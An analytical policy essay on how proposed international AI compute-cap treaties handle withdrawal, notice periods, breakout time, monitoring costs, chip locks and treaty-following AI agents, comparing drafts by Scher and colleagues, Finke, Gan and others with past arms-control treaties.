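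Article XV of the website draft makes the treaty permanent but allows withdrawal for extraordinary events, in the wording that arms treaties have used since 1963. The state must give the agency twelve months' notice, but it does not have to describe the events. Much of the article concerns what it must do in those twelve months:

- cooperate while the agency certifies that it will be unable to develop or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves;
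- hand over its large chip clusters to control that the agency approves, or disable them permanently;
- do the same with other equipment that could help to build superintelligence, such as machines for making advanced chips.

The definition of a large cluster covers any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. So if the United States left, it would have to give up or disable practically every AI data centre in the country.

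The notice period is twelve months because removing or disabling clusters and checking the result takes time. That is about three times the 120 days members have to move their clusters to declared sites when the treaty starts. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, a state is tempted to leave when it can gain a lot while the others stay bound. The Institute's clause is meant to eliminate that gain. It would also make leaving so burdensome that cautious governments might hesitate to join, as the insurance argument predicts.

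Article XV then exposes a former member to "Protective Actions" if credible evidence shows that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues mention sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disrupting a project. The departing state accepted this term when it joined, but the UN Charter overrides other treaties, so an attack would still need a basis in the Charter, such as self-defence or a Security Council decision.

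Scher and colleagues say they are not policymakers or well versed in international law, and that many of the numbers in their draft are guesses that need more study. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but warn that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors.

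### Finke's five years and four months

Lennart Finke presented his proposal at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026. The proposal assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed on a compute cap, while some less capable countries remain outside the agreement. It also assumes that no member can switch off another's data centres, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations.

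Finke's agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and would need the members' acceptance. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke prefers this to letting the organisation decide alone, because its conditions might be too lax for some governments and too strict for others.

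The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they had agreed on cuts. AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thinned, so Finke would apply the cap from the start and postpone only the conditions for lifting it. This explains the two stages, but not why the first should last exactly five years. Finke also warns that any fixed date lets companies that expect the cap to lapse prepare for a rapid expansion, and that the renewal vote gives lobbyists an obvious target.

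The four months' notice has a clearer basis. If a country outside the agreement had bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and started building a data centre for them, the members would want to be free to move ahead before the centre opened. According to figures Finke cites from the research group Epoch AI, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier site is 12 months, and the fastest completed frontier facility took about four. A notice period longer than four months could therefore keep a member bound while an outsider caught up.

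Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied. Finke wants a short period to protect the state that leaves, whereas the Institute wants a long one to protect the states that stay.

Finke gives two reasons to doubt the figure. It depends on members being unable to reliably predict or prevent an outsider's purchases of computing power, which good monitoring might change. It also depends on construction times staying the same, although smaller data centres might take less time to build. The worry about outsiders still seems realistic. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped without enforcing the limits on others, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years, well within Finke's five-year term.

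Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. The paper's reasons are the relative success of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships, and the controversial uses of exit clauses in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The naval treaty only weakly supports having no exit. Article XXIII let any party end the treaty for everyone with two years' notice, as long as it ended no earlier than 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended on the earliest date allowed. It is a better precedent for Finke's fixed term, though not an encouraging example of what happens when the term runs out.

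Without a withdrawal clause, a member of an agreement with a five-year term could leave early only with every member's consent or on one of the narrow grounds in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Article 56 of the Convention sometimes implies a right to leave, but it applies only to treaties with no provision on termination, and a five-year term is such a provision.

Finke suggests that an outsider's progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. That argument would probably fail, because Finke's withdrawal clause would show that the parties foresaw an outsider catching up.

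The paper leaves open what should happen if other members consider a withdrawal illegitimate. Its appendix lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. The error does not affect Finke's recommendation, which is based on construction times. With the correct figure, however, leaving Finke's agreement would take slightly longer than leaving the nuclear treaty, rather than less time as the appendix implies.

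### AI agents that obey a treaty

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi want to build treaty compliance into AI agents. A treaty-following agent would carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would break a chosen treaty. For example, it would refuse an official's order to attack another country's power grid in breach of that treaty. They argue that states could then make credible promises to each other about their agents, with less need for intrusive inspections.

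In *Mind The Gap* (2026), the agent would spend computing time before acting to consider whether its goal or next step raised a treaty issue, and would then decide whether that goal or step was lawful. *Mind The Gap* assumes that the agent can reflect on law in this way. Maas and Olasunkanmi think the growing legal skills of frontier models make this assumption more plausible, but they too list unsolved technical, legal and political problems.

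The agent would be the first to interpret the treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider two ways to guide its interpretation. It could apply the Vienna Convention's ordinary rules of treaty interpretation, or states could write special rules and create a tribunal for hard cases. They also want the law to treat an agent's actions as those of the state that deployed it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach.

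Under the paper's definition, the agent must follow the text of a treaty. An overseer's later order, such as a council's instruction to halt a training run, would bind the agent only if the treaty required it to follow such orders. The paper focuses on agents that states deploy and sets aside those of private companies, which train nearly all frontier models.

Treaty-following agents would make it harder for a government to violate a treaty through its own software while it remained a party, but the government would keep its right to withdraw. The treaty would still bind the state during the notice period, so its agents should keep refusing instructions that would violate it. Once the withdrawal took effect, the government could lawfully instruct them to follow a different treaty, or none.

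## Whether binding oversight of AI could survive exit and defiance

An AI agent built to obey a treaty would be free to ignore it once its government had left, and most compute caps and inspections would end the same way. A sceptic can build a general argument against binding oversight on this:

1. The leading AI powers will sign only if they can leave.
2. A state that leaves keeps its chips, models and staff.
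3. It could pass the treaty's limit before the others respond.
4. If it stays, an order to stop training works only if its government is willing and able to command its companies.

The sceptic concludes that the treaty protects the other parties only while each leading power wants to keep it.

Much the same is true of arms treaties in general, and they are still useful. A treaty can give a government reasons to stay, and can give the others time to prepare if that government decides to leave. The argument is strongest if the others would have too little time to prepare.

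### How far the premises hold

Major powers insist on a right to leave treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the main weapons treaties after it all contain one. On AI, the US government has sounded unwilling to accept even a temporary halt. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress.

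Governments may accept more outside control when they are frightened. Finke points out that states which saw nuclear war as an unacceptable risk let international inspectors into their facilities, and no voluntary agreement had produced that much outside control before. Those states still kept the right to withdraw on three months' notice. The sceptic's argument does not really depend on governments insisting on an exit clause, because a great power that walked out of a treaty without one would still have its chips, even though it had left unlawfully.

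What a country keeps after leaving matters more, because nobody can confiscate what engineers know, and a company can copy a finished model in minutes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that arms control does not fit AI at all. Inspectors can count and cap weapons, but AI is a general-purpose capability, and countries compete over its inputs, such as computing power, chip factories and talent.

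The reply is that some of those inputs are easy to count. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on treaty design, says few companies make advanced AI chips. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the processors, in a couple of plants, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for etching them. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a state cut off from new ones would gradually lose its capacity.

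That decline takes years, which is too slow to help in the first months after an exit. It would also be slowest in the two countries that matter most, since the United States is home to the chip designers and China is building its own supply chain.

A state with a large data centre could quickly pass a low limit on training compute. The Institute's draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. If a state had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40 percent of its rated speed), it would reach the limit in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Sixteen such chips, the most the draft allows outside a monitored site, would take about five years.

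However, the first model over the cap might give its owner no advantage, because companies have already released models trained with more computation than the cap allows. A decisive advantage would presumably take a much larger training run, and even the resulting system might not benefit its owner. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a system its makers could not control would kill them along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little reason to hurry to build one.

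The MIRI Technical Governance Team concedes that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it. Other states may then try to sabotage the project, or abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubt that sabotage would work.

The premise that a government may lack the authority to command its AI companies is well supported for now. In the Medellín case, even a president who wanted to carry out an international judgment could not make Texas obey. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. A US executive order of June 2026 began to set up an evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and incomplete. Legislation could provide the missing authority, as the EU's AI Act shows,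 but a government could still choose not to use it.

### How much warning the others would get

If a member that withdraws honours its notice period, it starts work on the forbidden model only after its membership ends. The other members' warning time is then the notice period plus the breakout time, which is how long the withdrawing member needs to build the model. If it starts work without waiting, they have only the breakout time. Oversight survives only if the warning time is longer than the time the other members need to detect the problem, decide what to do and act.

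The example below uses country A again. The notice periods come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (three months), Finke's proposal (four) and the Institute's draft (twelve). The other inputs are assumptions:

- With its chips, country A needs three months to train a model with the capability that the treaty was meant to prevent.
- Without them, it needs another four months to fit out a data centre, for a total of seven. Four months is the fastest completed build that Finke cites. New chips are available immediately.
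- The others need one month to detect a secret breach, two to decide and three to act, for instance by training a model of their own. That makes six months, or five if country A has announced its exit and they have nothing to detect.

In 1993, the Security Council took about two months to respond to North Korea's first notice of withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and then only asked it to reconsider.

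| Notice | Country A's chips | Warning if it honours the notice | Margin over 5 months | Warning if it ignores the notice | Margin over 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Retained | 3 + 3 = 6 | +1 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 months | Retained | 4 + 3 = 7 | +2 | 3 | −3 |
| 12 months | Retained | 12 + 3 = 15 | +10 | 3 | −3 |
| 3 months | Removed | 3 + 7 = 10 | +5 | 7 | +1 |
| 4 months | Removed | 4 + 7 = 11 | +6 | 7 | +1 |
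| 12 months | Removed | 12 + 7 = 19 | +14 | 7 | +1 |

A long notice period helps a great deal, but only if the withdrawing country honours it. There is a real possibility that it won't, because the United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty on the day it gave notice, and North Korea claimed in 2003 that it owed only one more day's notice before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

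The figures for removed chips overstate the warning time if country A ignores the notice period. Under the Institute's draft, a state gives up its chips during that period. If it starts a forbidden training run in the first week, it still has nearly all of them, and the warning is three months, not seven. The one-month margin exists only if the chips left the country, or stopped working, before the dispute began. Even with full cooperation, three months would probably be too short to remove a large country's chips, since the draft gives members 120 days just to move their clusters to declared sites when the treaty starts.

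The construction time could be wrong in either direction. Finke's record probably refers to Colossus, a data centre that xAI says it completed in 122 days. According to BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck, xAI put it in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, so the four months did not include putting up the building. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large sites that Epoch AI follows. If country A needed a year, the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site, its breakout time without chips would be 15 months. The others would then have a nine-month margin even if country A ignored the notice.

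But a state that hands over its chips keeps its buildings, power lines and cooling. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, by ambitioncapital, reports that xAI did part of that work much faster, taking only 19 days from installing racks of chips to training on them. That figure comes from an investor's newsletter and needs caution, but if it is roughly correct, country A could finish a forbidden model about four months after new chips arrived. The length of the warning would then depend mostly on how quickly it could get the chips. Computing hardware is also the largest expense, at $30 billion of the typical $44 billion cost per gigawatt of server power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*.

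Only some breaches could plausibly be detected within a month. Satellite images show when a builder clears land, adds a roof or installs cooling equipment, as Epoch AI explains, so a large new site would be hard to hide. To learn within a month what the chips in an existing building are computing, which satellite images do not show, the other parties would need inspectors on site or reliable monitoring equipment.

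A slow decision would matter more than any of this. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 but did not refer that finding to the Security Council until September 2026, fifteen months later. If the parties to an AI treaty took as long to decide and then three months to act, they would need eighteen months of warning. Only one case in the table provides that much, the one in which twelve months' notice is honoured and the chips are removed.

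The other parties also need a legal right to respond. If they want to respond to a lawful exit by resuming training, they have to leave the treaty too, and each must serve its own notice period. A country that took two months to decide would be free two months after country A, whether the notice period was three months or twelve. A clause like the Washington Naval Treaty's, which released every party when one left, would remove this delay, but a single exit would then end the cap for everyone.

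### Why the warning can shrink during a pause

Breakout time changes while a treaty is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through ideas that spread from the leader. If the follower secretly continues while the leader pauses, it has less to copy as the gap closes, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

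However, both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and in the model their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that broke the agreement after one year of the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. If the others took six months to respond, as assumed above, they would have enough time after one year but not after two. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start of the pause.

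Gan then asks whether the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. In the example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A secret breakout that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it. Suppose monitoring would uncover a breach at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the other side has *w* months in which a response would still help. The chance of catching a cheat in time is then 1 − e^(−*mw*), and a cheat that is caught gets only the payoff from racing. Cheating does not pay if

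*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 per unit of *m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that level the window has to be at least 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below this after 18.9 months, and from then on the required monitoring costs each country more than it gains from pausing.

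| Change to the example | How long cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |

All of these are shorter than five years, the length of the pause in Plan A. Under this proposal by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China would stop frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

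Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and nobody has measured what a pause or a breakout would be worth to either government. Deterrence in the model is also weaker than it sounds, because a country that cheated under the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68 percent of the time. The country complies only because it would lose so much if caught that cheating isn't worth the risk.

Catching up may also matter less than the model implies. In the same calibration, a follower that overtakes the paused leader still reaches the highest capability level second, because the leader restarts and moves faster. The "clock" is alarming only if a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because a country could use it in a war.

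The mechanism is more persuasive than the dates. A pause that restricts training but lets stocks of chips grow makes a later breakout faster. To address this, the Institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would let the treaty's council limit annual production of AI chips so that members could replace old chips but not stockpile new ones for use after an exit.

### Rulings against the length of a training run

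A state that stays in the treaty but defies it creates a similar timing problem. In the table's scenario, another state complains on the day a three-month training run begins.

| Step | Time from the complaint | State of the run |
|---|---|---|
| ICJ order in the LaGrand case (1999) | 1 day | Barely started |
| Accused state's clarification, Institute's draft | Up to 5 days | About 5 percent done |
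| ICJ provisional measures against the United States, Nicaragua case (1984) | 31 days | About a third done |
| ICJ judgment on the merits, Nicaragua case (1986) | More than 26 months | Finished almost two years earlier |

A full court case would take too long to stop a training run. The court could later hold the state responsible and award compensation, but the state would already have the model. A provisional order can arrive in time. Even the ICJ can issue one overnight, as it did in LaGrand, but states obey such orders only about half the time.

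Scher and colleagues wrote tighter deadlines into their draft. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the council calls for an inspection of a suspected site, the state must grant access within 24 hours. The drafters hope these deadlines are short enough that other members will wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

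But the council itself has no deadline and can order such an inspection only by consensus. In the two-member version, the United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, even though disputes between those two countries are the most important for the treaty to settle.

Even five days may be too long, because at the speed calculated earlier, a large data centre could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in three days, before its government had to explain anything. A low cap therefore works better if companies need approval before they start, which the draft requires for permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP. A slow decision then delays the training run instead of letting it finish. Requiring approval helps only with companies and governments that ask for it. If one starts a run in secret, the agency must still detect it and order it to stop.

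Orders about deployment present a different difficulty from orders to stop training. An order to stop training applies to particular chips in a particular building, and if it works, the finished model never exists. It should also cover the partly trained copies that developers save, or the company can resume training from one of them later.

When an overseer orders a state to stop deploying a model, copies may already exist in several countries. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits a second could send abroad in about 13 minutes. The order binds only the state that receives it, so the overseer would need a separate order for each member that hosts a copy and would have no authority over non-members. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, no order can recall the copies.

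A late order to stop deploying a model can still prevent future harm from it, while a late order to stop training can prevent very little. But compliance with deployment orders is harder to check. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence.

### Disarmament on exit

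The Institute's draft would require a member that leaves to surrender or disable its chips, rather than letting it keep them. Every member would have to accept this duty on joining. In practice, a departing member would have to agree again when it left, because inspectors cannot remove chips that a government is guarding.

Anyone can unplug, ship or crush a chip with existing technology, but proving that a state has hidden none is harder. Scher thinks large data centres would be easy to find, since one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home and a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. He is much less sure about finding small clusters.

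Members could also use the rule against a rival. They help decide whether a departing member has become harmless and must approve whoever takes control of its equipment, so they could keep demanding more. Under the draft, cooperation helps a departing member avoid forcible "Protective Actions", and an unfriendly government could use an incomplete handover as a pretext for an attack.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond those they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. The timing example suggests that such duties would work very well against a state that leaves lawfully, which is the least worrying kind.

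### Chips that need several parties' approval

Hardware controls could keep breakout time long even when a state ignores its notice period. Scher and colleagues mention two versions. In one, the United States and China install switches in each other's large clusters, and either can permanently shut down the other's. In the other, every new AI chip has a lock that disables it unless several parties regularly approve its use.

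If the parties cannot agree on what to do, a cluster with a shutdown switch keeps running, while a chip that needs renewed approval stops. Requiring renewed approval is safer against a state that breaks the rules but riskier for everyone else, because a dispute or a technical fault could disable chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

Both governments and the companies that design and make the chips would have to agree. Secure versions do not yet exist. Scher says current chips are not secure enough for this use, because the adversary is a state that owns them and may be able to tamper with them. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a summary of that proposal, puts the time needed to develop its verification technology at one to two years. Older chips without locks would remain in use for a few years, and a country that can make its own chips could leave the locks out.

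Abuse is a serious risk because whoever can refuse approval can threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan. Chinese suspicion of American chip controls is already strong. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai complains that US export rules pull scattered, small-scale demand for computing worldwide into an American regulatory network. A government that sees the existing rules this way is unlikely to let Washington hold the only key. Requiring the consent of, say, three of five key-holders would stop any one from shutting down a rival alone, but each power would still worry about how the other four might vote.

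### Infrastructure in third countries

A third option from Scher and colleagues is to put important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. Both the owner and the host country would have to agree. The technology is already in use, since companies rent computing power across borders.

The main obstacle to rebuilding American AI data centres abroad is their size. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centres in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity and 2.5 percent of China's, but about 25 percent of Japan's, 50 percent of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at around $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, so rebuilding 30 gigawatts abroad would cost about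 $900 billion.

A treaty could instead move abroad only the few sites large enough for the biggest training runs, since other countries can host some gigawatt-scale centres. The sites left at home would have to be too small or too poorly connected to be combined for such a run, and inspectors would have to keep checking that.

The host could also abuse its position by demanding money, copying the models or seizing the chips, and other states would then have to worry about the host instead. A small host would also be vulnerable to pressure from the owner. The United States, for example, has imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court even though the court is based in a friendly country. Neither the United States nor China is likely to move military or intelligence computing abroad, whatever it agrees to for commercial companies.

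### Standing national laws

A country's legislature can pass a law that binds AI companies directly without a treaty, although a treaty could require each member to pass one before joining. The law could forbid large training runs without approval and give a named official the power to stop a run. It could also cover companies' work abroad, as national laws under the Chemical Weapons Convention do, so that developers could not escape it by moving a run to another country. The law would need no new technology except a way to find out which runs are under way.

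Writing the obligations into national law is the best remedy for a government that is willing to comply but lacks the power. It also offers some protection after an exit, because the law could outlast the country's membership. But a legislature that agreed with the exit could repeal the law in a few weeks, and an executive could decline to enforce it. In China, where the courts do not check the Communist Party's leadership, such a law would restrain companies much more than the government. Such laws also tend to exempt military systems, as the EU's AI Act does.

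A minister might abuse the power to punish a company that criticised the government, or to help a competitor. Prompt review by a court would reduce that risk. The training run should stay paused during the review, because otherwise the company might finish it before the judges ruled.

### Fast provisional orders

Treaty members could create a small standing panel that must answer an urgent request within, say, 48 hours. Its orders might lapse after 30 days unless a larger body confirmed them. All members would have to accept this procedure in advance, and none could veto an order against itself. The procedure needs no technology, but the panel could not decide anything useful in two days without evidence from monitoring already in place.

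A rival could abuse such a procedure by filing weak complaints. Three successive 30-day halts would delay a lawful three-month run by three months. Requiring a state to pay for chips left idle by its baseless complaint would discourage this, though perhaps not if the state valued the delay more than the money.

Speed also does not make a government obey. A fast order is most useful when combined with one of the other remedies. If national law already lets an official enforce the panel's orders, a willing government can act the same day. If the chips need regular approval to run, the approving parties can withhold it from the site named in the order, so enforcement depends much less on the government's willingness to comply.

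### Whether states would join a treaty they could not easily leave

All the remedies that work against an unwilling government have to be in place before it becomes unwilling, which makes them hard for states to accept. States join treaties partly because the right to leave limits what they can lose, and disabling a country's chips when it leaves removes most of the value of that right. The United States and China might prefer no treaty to one that let a rival switch off their data centres.

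Secrecy also makes governments reluctant to accept oversight. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the monitoring that reassures one side can reveal sensitive information about the other. A government may be willing to stop training AI but still refuse to let foreigners see how its data centres work.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects rewards and penalties to attract members. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, while outsiders would lose access to chips and face import bans on their AI services. This is a reasonable way to attract countries that depend on American or Chinese technology, but it gives the United States and China much less reason to join, since they already have what the coalition would offer or withhold.

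Equal burdens might help more. A shutdown switch is easier to accept if the other side has the same one, and a production limit is easier to accept if it freezes the ratio of chips between the United States and China. But the burdens would rarely be exactly equal. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, so a freeze would preserve a lead that China wants to close. The United States, meanwhile, worries that China would use the pause to catch up in secret.

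A treaty could also make exit easier when a country outside the agreement has started to catch up, which is the fairest reason a government can give for leaving. If the agency confirmed such a threat, the treaty could release all its members together without making any of them give up their chips. A state that left for other reasons would still face the stricter terms. Any member that wanted to leave on the easier terms would therefore press the agency to confirm a threat.

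Governments could also develop the monitoring before deciding on a cap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Scher and colleagues outline a similar process in which the two countries would first share limited information, later give each other advance notice of major training runs, and only then negotiate a ban. In the early stages, neither government would have to give up its chips or its right to leave. Both would also learn how quickly each could detect a forbidden run, which the timing example had to assume.
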